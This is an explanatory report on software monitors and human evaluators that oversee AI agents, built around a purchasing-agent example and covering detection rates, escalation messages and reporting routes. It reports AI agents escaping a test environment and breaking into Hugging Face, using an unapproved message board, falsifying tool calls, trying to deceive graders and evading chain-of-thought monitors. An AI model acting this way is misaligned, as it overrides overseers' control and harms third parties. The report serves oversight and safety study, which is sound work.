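# Observers of AI agents: what they can report, recommend, record and enforce, and what people must decide

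## What is an observer of AI agents, and what powers can it have?

An observer of AI agents is a system or person whose task is to watch agents at work, without doing their work or setting their goals. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading a request, looking up prices, placing an order and checking the reply. An agent can act wrongly, often faster than any colleague could follow. AI developers and the firms that use agents have therefore begun to monitor them with software, and some developers have also given outside evaluators access. Some observers can only read what agents do, while others can stop an order before it goes out. People usually keep the power to shut an agent down, overrule a commercial decision or change an agent's objective (the goal and limits that an authorised person has given it), for reasons that depend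 on what the observer is and which powers it holds.

An agent acts through tool calls, which are individual requests to software, such as placing an order or running a command. The trajectory is everything the agent saw, wrote and did during one task. An observer that sees only single tool calls, rather than the whole trajectory, may miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

Observers come in two kinds. A monitor is software, either a set of fixed rules or another AI model. OpenAI uses one to watch its internal coding agents. It is built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, and it reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning to look for conduct at odds with the user's intent or company rules (Tarre 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). An embedded evaluator is a person from an outside body who works inside an AI company with access to its systems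 and records. By mid-October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were working this way at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. People can also test monitors. That month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

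Observers also serve two functions, audit and defence. Audit means recording what agents did and checking it against the rules. Defence means spotting a harmful action and delaying it if the observer has the power to. An auditor can spend a week on a case and wants the complete file, but an observer doing defence may have only seconds and must work from what the agent has done so far. Embedded evaluators mostly do audit, while monitors can do either or both.

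### The purchasing agent and the six powers

For example, a firm might let an AI agent buy its supplies, with a limit of £10,000 a day with any one supplier and a monitor watching the agent. The purchasing director is the agent's accountable owner, the named person who can approve, refuse, stop or change its work and who answers for it. One morning the agent orders £6,200 of packaging. That afternoon it prepares another order, for £5,900, with the same supplier. Neither order breaks the limit alone, but together they come to £12,100. Perhaps the agent has split one purchase to get round the limit, or perhaps two warehouses ran short on the same day and nobody had set the agent up to keep a running total.

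The monitor's options for handling the afternoon order depend on the powers the firm has given it. The table lists these powers from least to most effect on the agent's work.

| Power | What it adds | What the monitor could do about the afternoon order |
|---|---|---|
| See | Access to the trajectory, or to part of it | Read the £5,900 order and add it to the morning's £6,200 |
| Record | Evidence that other people can check later | Store both orders, their times and the agent's written reasons |
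| Report | A person who knows | Send the director an alert: £12,100 with one supplier, against a limit of £10,000 |
| Recommend | A proposed response | Suggest cutting the order to £3,800, or placing it tomorrow |
| Hold | Time, during which the order cannot take effect | Keep the order from the supplier until the director has looked at it |
| Decide | A final answer | Cancel the order, or approve it above the limit |

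An observer can have one power without the next. It needs access to see what an agent does, but a monitor with plenty of access may still keep no record. If the order is to count as evidence a month later, the firm needs an audit record, stored under set rules on who may open it, how the firm protects it from alteration and how long it is kept. Somebody must then read the record for it to inform anyone. A firm may also separate seeing from reporting deliberately. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and CNA reported that those on the lowest tier may carry out narrow investigations but need approval to publish.

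An alert is a notice that an action or trajectory may be harmful or unauthorised. Here, software only needs to add two numbers to raise one. A sensible recommendation requires more knowledge, such as what the firm wants, whether the packaging can wait a day, or whether another supplier stocks it. A monitor without that knowledge does better to escalate, which means passing the case to a person with the authority to decide it, without recommending a remedy.

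Holding is different again, since it depends on where the monitor sits. A hold is a temporary, reversible block on one action or one agent until someone reviews it. To impose one, the monitor needs an enforcement point, a place between agent and tool where software can refuse an action before it takes effect. A monitor that reads a copy of the order log has no such place, and better judgement would not give it one. It also needs the firm's permission, because a mistaken hold leaves a warehouse without boxes. (Even at an enforcement point there are rules that no monitor can enforce, for formal reasons.)

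Deciding closes the case. The director might approve the order, cancel it, raise the limit, or order a shutdown, which ends the agent's operation along with its helper agents, credentials and pending actions. If a firm lets only an accountable owner or another authorised human body take such a step, the step is a reserved decision. Reserving it is a choice about authority, since the firm could technically let the monitor cancel orders permanently, but the monitor could not then answer to the board or the supplier for the result. The line between holding and deciding is also less clear than the table suggests. If the supplier's price expires at five o'clock and the director is on a plane, holding the order until morning has the same effect as refusing it.

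An observer with a higher power does not always have the lower ones. A company card with a spending cap declines a payment over the cap without recording why the cardholder wanted to make it, and possibly without notifying the finance department. A firm could likewise let its purchasing monitor hold purchases without requiring it to report them.

### After the task or before the action

OpenAI's monitor reviews an agent's session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. It can therefore read the whole trajectory, but by then the agent has already acted. An observer can also check an AI system's work before anyone receives it. In Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*, Daryl Plummer, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, gives the example of one AI system translating a text and another checking the translation for accuracy and context.

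A review that evening would show the purchasing firm both orders and the agent's reasons for each, but only after the supplier had received the orders. How much the delay matters depends on whether the supplier accepts cancellations. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) illustrates this with bank fraud. Banks catch some fraud as it happens and some only afterwards, and late detection is still very useful if the bank can reverse the transfer. If nobody can undo the action, a later review can only help with future actions.

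A check before the action would come in time for the afternoon order. But it would also delay every legitimate order, and the monitor would have only the trajectory so far to go on; when the morning order was placed, there was nothing to catch. Speed also limits who can do the checking. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for a person to supervise, so engineers have to set its limits beforehand. Similarly, a director has time to judge the orders of an agent that places one an hour, but at hundreds a minute the checks must rely almost entirely on rules written earlier.

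### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish "control" from "oversight" because academic and policy writing often conflates them. They start from work on company boards, which defines control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching others act without taking part. For AI systems, they use "control" for technical or operational measures that work before or during operation, and "oversight" for measures that belong to policy and governance, come after the fact, or both. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight more often detects or repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid future ones.

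Oversight therefore cannot prevent anything unless it is backed by a control. Manheim and Homewood give the example of anomaly detection, where software flags something odd and a person then has to step in with a control. Without the control, people only learn of the loss sooner. On this account, a purchasing monitor that sees, records, reports and recommends does oversight, and it becomes part of a control when the firm lets it hold orders. The £10,000 limit is also a control. They argue that control needs either limits defined in advance or a person's immediate judgement about what to allow, and the purchasing firm uses both. A monitor that blocks every order above £10,000 is applying a decision that a person at the firm has already made.

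The distinction between oversight and control is not always clear. The paper calls it "active oversight" when a person watches a system live and intervenes, though the intervention itself looks like control in the ordinary sense. It also shows that a factory line with a human quality inspector can be described as an automated line with oversight added or as one larger system with a control inside it, and management has to choose between the two. The purchasing firm could likewise describe its monitor as an overseer of the agent or as a component of the ordering system, and the supplier would receive the same orders either way. The paper is conceptual and does not measure whether firms that keep the terms apart run safer systems. Its practical advice, which does not depend on the terms, is that a firm should write down for each method when it acts, which risks it addresses, what people do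 in it, what conditions it relies on, how it can fail, and when someone will review it.

### From "AI Guardians" to guardian agents

The proposal that AI should do some of this watching dates back to at least August 2016 (UW CSE, 2016). *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016) called for "AI Guardians", a second layer of AI systems that would check whether working systems had strayed from their programmers' guidelines and bring them back if they had.

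Their case for using AI rests on three features of the systems to be watched. The systems keep learning after launch, so they can drift from their guidelines in ways that no person could track in real time. They are opaque, because companies keep them secret, the public lacks the technical knowledge, or they are too large for even their programmers to understand. And they make many choices on their own. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni applied the argument to auditors, inspectors and police, who they say cannot keep AI within the law without help from AI programs. Neither paper tests its argument with an experiment. The 2016 article calls for research, and it only asserts that no human could establish why a fleet of drones kept crashing.

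The guardians they imagined had quite different powers. An interrogator would investigate the drone crashes. An auditor would examine a hospital system's treatment recommendations, and a monitor would ride along in a self-driving car in case the car learned to speed from the human drivers around it. An enforcer could go further by alerting a military contractor's clients or suspending its clearance if the contractor ignored warnings about its weak cyber defences. They also imagined "ethics bots", closer to advisers than to observers, which would infer a user's moral preferences from past behaviour and steer that user's machines accordingly.

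They argued that a guardian need not be cleverer than the system it guards, just as a circuit breaker is no more sophisticated than a house's wiring. The comparison works for the £10,000 limit, where the monitor only has to check a sum against a threshold. It works less well for judging whether the agent split the order on purpose, because no single measurement settles that. How well monitors judge such questions has to be tested by experiment. The article also reports a drawback of automatic intervention. Drivers complained that emergency braking systems stopped their cars for no reason and put the traffic behind them at risk.

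The Etzionis insisted that humans should have the ultimate say over both working systems and guardians, and that every one of them should have an off switch. They thought the people who build and use the technology should hold that authority because they bear the responsibility. The enforcer that suspends a clearance fits awkwardly with this, unless a person has approved the suspension or can quickly undo it. In March 2023, when more than 1,000 technology executives, researchers and scholars called for a six-month pause on advanced AI, Issues in Science and Technology's *Call for Pause on Advancing AI Systems* (2023) again put forward the Etzionis' "tiered decision-making system" as a possible means of oversight.

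By then the idea was becoming a product category. Gartner published its first market guide to "guardian agents" on 25 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Gartner defined them as agents that supervise other AI agents and help keep their actions within goals and boundaries. They can also intervene. According to the guide's summary, quoted on the website of Cato Networks, a vendor that appears in the guide, they "monitor and block risky actions". Plummer likewise describes them as redirecting or blocking actions. His reason is that there are too few people to check everything AI systems do, which is plausible, though his article includes no measurements of how well the products perform.

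Gartner sorts guardian agents into three types. As Deloitte words them, monitors observe and track actions for a person or another AI to follow up, reviewers check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use, and protectors adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is running. This report uses "monitor" more broadly, for any software observer, including one that can hold an order. Deloitte adds that designers can have a guardian agent either escalate to people or act autonomously. A purchasing director buying one should therefore ask the vendor whether the product would cancel the £5,900 order at two in the morning or hold it for a person.

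## What can an observer see, and how reliably does it detect harm?

A monitor can hold or cancel the £5,900 order only if it detects a sign that something may be wrong, which depends on what the firm lets it read. Monitors of AI agents mainly use tool calls, system logs, messages between agents and the model's written reasoning. Even with access to all four, a monitor can miss harm and raise many false alarms.

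### What each input shows and misses

Tool calls show most directly what an agent did. The record of the afternoon order gives the supplier, the amount and the time, which is enough to check a spending limit. It does not give the reason, so a purchase deliberately split in two looks the same as two honest purchases. Some calls may also never reach the monitor, as METR found in March 2026 when one of its staff spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitoring missed agents running outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and every call by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task.

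System logs record what computers and networks did, such as logins, file reads and permission changes. They do not depend on what the agent reports about its own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Record reported that Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse. The company could tell that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but not whose agents were responsible or what their goal was.

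Messages between agents can show that several agents are working together, but a monitor can only read the channels its owners know about. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, all in separate test environments, that used a message board nobody had approved. A monitor that watched only the tool OpenAI provides for agents to work together would have missed the board.

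Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while it works out what to do. It is the input most likely to show an agent's purpose. For example, the purchasing agent might write that two warehouses are short of boxes, or that a smaller order would stay under the limit. Charnock and colleagues report METR's finding that access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. But a chain of thought is also model output, and it may leave out what drove the decision. Models can also do some tasks without writing any reasoning.

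The records may be incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts (the written records of trajectories), mostly for mundane reasons such as test environments restarting. They also found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. This finding is in tension with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors ultimately see.

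A monitor therefore needs some way to treat missing evidence. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes one as part of a design called A-IDS, short for Agentic-Process Intrusion Detection System. The design compares what the monitor has observed with a list of things that should have happened by now, and puts each item in one of four states. Suppose the purchasing firm requires the director's approval before an agent goes over the limit:

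- **Observed:** the monitor finds a valid approval.
- **Unobserved:** it finds none, although the approval system was recording properly.
- **Violated:** the records show something contrary to the rule, such as an order that went out before the approval.
- **Unknown:** the approval system was down for an hour, say, and nobody can tell.

Even "Unobserved" does not prove that the director never approved, since approval by telephone would leave no record. Brömme also defines a ratio, the number of Observed items divided by the number due. If five checks are due and the monitor can confirm three, the ratio is 0.6. The other two may be violations, or they may be unconfirmed only because a log is broken, so the firm should report them separately and not treat 0.6 as a score for the agent's conduct.

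### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

In the A-IDS design, the monitored agent has no authority over the monitor's rules, settings, credentials or stored evidence, and cannot stop the monitor running. In the purchasing firm, an agent that could edit the rules could raise its own limit to £20,000. With the monitor's credentials it could clear its own alert, and with access to the evidence it could delete the morning's order. Brömme proposes that information flow from the agent to the monitor, with no control flowing back. People would change the rules through a set procedure and keep the old versions, so they could judge each task by the rules in force at the time. The monitor should not rewrite its own rules in response to what it observes.

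During the July incident, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). There they could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Once an agent can reach a monitor's credentials, the monitor is no longer separate from the agent, even if the agent doesn't use them.

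A monitor that is separate from the agent still has to read text that the agent wrote or fetched, and if the monitor is an AI model, that text can sway its judgement. To limit the damage, Brömme proposes giving the AI model that interprets text no power over rules, credentials, evidence or enforcement. The rest of the system would treat its output as a claim to weigh against other sources. The design offers no meaningful assurance if one adversary controls the agent, every source of observation and the rules. Brömme has not tested it, so the paper supports the reasoning behind separation but does not show how much harm such a system would catch.

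### OpenAI's figures for its coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 disclosure about its internal coding agents gives some of the most detailed public figures on a working monitor. Tarre reported that the monitor had been running for five months and had covered tens of millions of trajectories. It did not cover less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly on bespoke or local setups. The monitor received the agents' reasoning, their tool calls and the results, the messages from users and developers, and the model's answers. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigned a category and a severity level and alerted staff to suspicious cases, which they then had to open. People saw only the conversations the monitor had flagged, which OpenAI presented as a privacy protection.

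No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious conduct such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, and many of those came from staff testing the system. The alerts led to some fixes. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction, and OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged it. Rewording the instructions made such attempts rarer but did not end them.

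Zero alerts at the highest level could mean that no agent schemed, or that the monitor missed the ones that did. OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many harmful cases the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as some they had not. The latest monitor also made no errors on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI said the test was in several respects easier than real use.

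The 99.9% coverage figure also applies only to coding agents, so it doesn't measure how much other work is monitored. The July incident, for example, happened in cybersecurity tests, where OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running.

### How many alerts are real?

Three measures describe how well a monitor detects harm:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags.
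- **False-positive rate** is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags by mistake.
- **Precision** is the share of its alerts that concern real harm.

When harm is rare, a monitor with high recall and a low false-positive rate usually does not have high precision. For example, if 100 of 1,000,000 trajectories are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 90 of the harmful trajectories and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Only 90 of its roughly 1,090 alerts are real, so its precision is about 8%.

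In general, if *p* is the share of trajectories that are harmful, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay as they were.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | about 1,000 | 9% |
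| False-positive rate falls to 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 trajectories are harmful, not 100 | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

Perfect recall would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct, because harmless trajectories outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1 and produce most of the alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate raises that share far more, but it usually means requiring stronger evidence before raising an alert, which tends to lower recall. How much recall a firm should give up depends on the harm. It can accept a few missed cases when £5,900 of packaging is at stake, but not when an agent has access to the payroll.

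OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts among at least ten million trajectories, so even if all of them were false, its false-positive rate at that level was at most about 0.01%. That is a good rate, but it doesn't measure recall, since a monitor that never raised an alert would have a false-positive rate of zero.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce flags at roughly that rate even if no agent had done anything wrong, so the number of flags is a poor guide to the amount of harm. Somebody has to look at the cases. Software first filters and summarises the flags, and people at Anthropic then review about 50 a week, or one flag in 2,000.

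### From flag to reviewer

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, focuses its criticism on such filtering. It examines how companies test monitors that review agents' work after the event. OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many get through the later filters to a human reviewer. GovAI points out that OpenAI's comparison with employee reports means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

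People could identify far fewer harmful cases than a monitor's published catch rate suggests, because losses at each stage multiply. In an invented example, a company monitors 95% of its agents' work, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful cases it receives, the filters pass on half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. People then identify about 34% of the harmful cases (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80), although the published catch rate would be 90%. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. Charnock and colleagues note that the company has also said it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages, and that it occasionally changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

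Filters are still necessary, since nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week with any care. GovAI's complaint is that outsiders cannot tell what the filters throw away. It recommends that companies publish:

1. the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use;
2. the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review;
3. the share of those that reviewers then escalate;
4. the time between an attack and its detection.

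Its fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones, since otherwise the second and third figures mean little. METR's work at Anthropic confirmed that monitors can be evaded, and a test made up of clumsy attacks would not reveal that. GovAI's criticism falls on OpenAI and Anthropic, which were, as far as it knew, the only companies to have published anything about this kind of monitoring.

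### Can a model monitor its own kind?

OpenAI's monitor and the agents it watches both run on recent OpenAI models. Critics objected that this defeats the purpose of monitoring, because companies monitor agents when they do not fully trust the model, and if a model began to scheme, another copy of it might not report the scheming.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitoring accepted the concern and said that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But he defended the choice, arguing that the most capable models make the best monitors and that OpenAI checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. Most of the misconduct OpenAI sees also does not require collusion, since agents become fixated on finishing a task or appearing to have finished it.

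How much the extra monitors help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful trajectories, only 1% gets past both when their misses are unrelated, but up to 10% does when they miss the same ones. Older models from the same company may share training data and methods with the newer ones, and a small model trained on a larger model's output could inherit its faults. Brömme makes a similar point about evidence in general, that separate sources are not necessarily independent because they may fail for the same reason. The researcher's argument is reasonable for agents that cut corners, but for a model that was scheming, it depends on measurements of collusion that OpenAI has yet to publish.

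### Eight days to an alert

The July incident shows how long detection can take even at a company with several monitoring systems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents searched online for the answers to the test. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

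| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared service, and take it offline |
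| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems, and staff begin stopping the tests |
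| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. The alert that prompted OpenAI's response came more than eight days later, six days after the break-in ended, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports a delay of roughly ten days between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation.

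Neither company could tell from its own logs alone who was behind the attack that Hugging Face had announced, so identifying the attacker took evidence from both. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. It had also found the address of one of OpenAI's servers while investigating. Better logs at either company might have shortened the search.

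The delay also arose partly because what some people at the company knew did not reach those who could have put the facts together. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the message board to move around the network. But OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier reaction.

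OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. This is plausible, because the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the software that graded them. But OpenAI made this claim after the breach, when it already knew what to look for. It has since extended the monitoring to its frontier models' training and tests, and aims to cover every workload that connects a model to tools.

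Reading the evidence afterwards was slow as well. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to cover, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000, according to Charnock and colleagues. The investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so they faced a smaller version of OpenAI's own problem.

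### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

OpenAI's confidence in its new monitoring rests largely on models stating their intentions. GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing on 3 September 2026, does so less reliably than earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability, the extent to which a model's chain of thought contains the evidence a monitor needs to catch misconduct. At most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the monitor had the full context.

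Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9% on its system card's measure of this, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can shape its reasoning on request can also keep incriminating material out of it. Astra can also do more without written reasoning.

In its safety overview, OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. It said the evidence came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thought the risk might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests.

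More harmful trajectories can go undetected even when a new model produces fewer of them, if the monitor's recall falls. In the earlier example, a monitor with 90% recall missed 10 of 100 harmful trajectories. If a new model produced only 50 but recall fell to 50%, the monitor would miss 25. OpenAI's results do not show whether this happened with Astra, but they do show that recall measured on one model may not hold for the next, so companies need to retest their monitors with each release.

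Astra uses looped Transformers, a technique in which a model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that OpenAI's example would lead other companies to take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They said it had not necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

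## What does an observer report and recommend, and to whom?

An observer's report can contain four kinds of statement: what happened, which rule it may have broken, how sure the observer is, and what it recommends. For the packaging firm's afternoon order, they might be:

- **What happened:** the agent ordered £6,200 of packaging in the morning and prepared a £5,900 order with the same supplier in the afternoon.
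- **Which rule:** the second order would take the day's total over the £10,000 limit. If the firm also forbids splitting purchases, the agent may have broken that rule too.
- **How sure:** certain about the total, unsure about the split.
- **Recommendation:** hold the order until the director answers.

It helps to keep these separate because the director may accept one and reject another. Confidence has to be attached to a specific claim, since "70% likely" means little unless the director knows whether it refers to the overspend or to a deliberate split. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of how to test and run such agents, adds that the reader needs to know which cases produced the figure and whether the present case resembles them. Percentages that nobody has checked against real outcomes make a monitor's alerts more persuasive but not more reliable.

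### Why the facts do not settle the recommendation

Suppose the monitor is 70% sure that the agent split the purchase on purpose. The firm would lose £2,000 if such an order went through, and a hold would prevent the whole loss. Holding an honest order would cost £500 in late delivery. If *p* is the probability that the order is improper, *L* the loss from letting an improper order through and *C* the cost of holding an honest one, holding is the cheaper choice when

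*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Here the threshold is 20%, so the monitor should recommend a hold. But if the warehouse is about to run out of boxes and would have to stop work, a mistaken hold might cost £8,000. The threshold then rises to 80%, which is above the 70%, so the director should let the order go through. Only the stock in the warehouse differs between the two cases, and the agent's trajectory may not show it.

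Even if an order would certainly break a rule, the director can grant an exception. A remedy can also satisfy a rule but defeat its purpose. For example, the monitor could suggest cutting the order to £3,800 and buying the rest tomorrow. Both days would stay within the limit, but the firm would have split a purchase to get round it, which is what the monitor suspected the agent of doing.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests, in an addendum on AI agents to the government's AI technical standard, that agencies set up a "control tower", a central system for overseeing their agents. Its possible functions include "recommending or automating actions to manage incidents". An agency should permit recommending and automating separately, since a person can reject a poor recommendation, though people sometimes accept one too readily.

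### From an alert to a recorded answer

Jarmak recommends that exact rules handle exact violations, such as a breach of the £10,000 limit, that AI models handle cases that depend on context, such as a suspected split, and that a named person give the final verdict. Each layer should pass its evidence to the next, because a director who receives only a risk score must either repeat the investigation or accept the score without checking it.

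The alert then needs a severity rating, which should reflect how much harm would follow if the suspicion were correct, how soon, and whether anyone could undo it. Severity is separate from the observer's confidence that the suspicion is correct. For example, a 10% chance that an agent has copied the payroll deserves a faster response than a certain overspend of £5.

Next, the alert goes to an owner, who in Jarmak's account must be able to reject the work, ask for more evidence, narrow what the agent may do, or let it continue. Naming an owner without those powers "assigns accountability without control". The owner's answer goes on record with the time and the reason. If nobody answers, the record should show that, and the firm should not count silence as approval.

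Jarmak lists what an escalation message should contain: the owner, the outcome at stake, the evidence, the options, a recommendation, the reason the system cannot decide, what is on pause, and what will end the pause. It should also put a question that the owner can answer in one line. A message about the afternoon order might look like this:

| Element | Message |
|---|---|
| Owner | Purchasing director; finance director if there is no answer by 16:15 |
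| Question | May the agent place the £5,900 packaging order today? |
| Outcome at stake | £12,100 with one supplier in a day, against a limit of £10,000; the quoted price expires at 17:00 |
| Evidence | Both orders, with times, delivery addresses and the agent's written reasons |
| Confidence | Certain that the total exceeds the limit; unable to tell whether the agent split one purchase |
| Options | Approve an exception, reduce the order, ask for more evidence, or reject it |
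| Recommendation | Ask both warehouses what they need today, and approve an exception only if the need is real |
| Why the monitor cannot decide | Only the director may exceed the limit, and the monitor cannot see stock levels |
| On pause | This order only; the agent may continue with other suppliers |
| What ends the pause | The owner's answer, valid for this order at this price |

The last row prevents the agent from using an old approval for a new action. If the agent raised the order to £7,000 after the director had approved £5,900, it would have to ask again.

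Jarmak also separates deciding that a case meets an escalation rule from deciding the case. The monitor can be right to send the director every daily total above £10,000 even if the director is right to approve this one. If the firm counted the alert as false because the director approved the total, and adjusted the monitor accordingly, the monitor would gradually learn to predict what the director approves instead of applying the firm's rule.

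The message format comes from Jarmak's practice with a group of coding agents, and Jarmak has not measured whether it saves reviewers time or helps them catch more errors. The evidence is better for showing people only selected cases. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which escalating chosen cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%. That experiment covered covert misbehaviour in a test setting, not purchasing or ordinary software review.

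### Who should receive the report?

The director is the natural recipient for one packaging order, but other recipients can do things that the director cannot.

| Recipient | What it can do | Weakness of the route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Correct an order or a setting within minutes | May have caused the problem, or may want to keep the agent running |
| A separate safety team | Compare cases across departments and challenge the operator | Knows less about the business, and may lack power to stop anything |
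| The board | Change company policy and question executives | Meets too rarely for live cases, and relies on summaries |
| A regulator | Investigate, warn other companies and, where the law allows, impose penalties | Knows little about the company, and covers only some incidents |

A company can use all four for different matters. The operator gets reports about individual orders. If the monitor finds a dozen pairs of orders just over the limit in a month, the safety team should look for a common cause. The board needs to know how often operators approve exceptions and how many severe alerts went unanswered, but it doesn't need the agent's reasons for buying boxes.

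Reporting a problem to the operator fails if the operator caused it. For example, the purchasing director might have told the agent to keep every order small enough to avoid the finance department's attention. An operator can also cause a problem without bad intent. In one case that OpenAI's monitor flagged, the developer's instructions had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. A firm can partly guard against this by checking whether the alert's recipient wrote the instructions or gave the approval in question and, if so, sending the alert to someone who does not work for that person.

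Unanswered alerts are easier to handle than badly answered ones, because software can pass them to a deputy after a set time. Only severe alerts should go beyond the deputy automatically, because false alerts can greatly outnumber real ones and would soon overwhelm senior staff. But a deadline doesn't correct a poor answer. OpenAI's staff answered the alert of 27 June that preceded the Hugging Face break-in, but they let the test continue. Someone outside the test would have had to review that decision, or reopen the case when related evidence appeared on 5 July.

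### Reporting outside the company

If everyone in the internal reporting chain has a reason to keep an agent running, a right to report outside it may be the only way to get an independent answer. But outside reports can also do harm, because trajectories contain trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses that an attacker could use. A report of suspected fraud can also damage a director or a supplier even if an investigation later clears them.

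These objections are strongest against letting software send its own alerts to a regulator. If only 8% of a monitor's alerts were correct, as in the earlier example, the regulator would receive more than eleven unfounded accusations for every sound one. It is better to give the right to report to a person who has examined the evidence. Confidentiality is then mainly a reason to limit who receives the report and how much evidence goes with it.

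SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general models), takes roughly this approach for certain employees. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the Attorney General and the state's Office of Emergency Services may pass employees' reports to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

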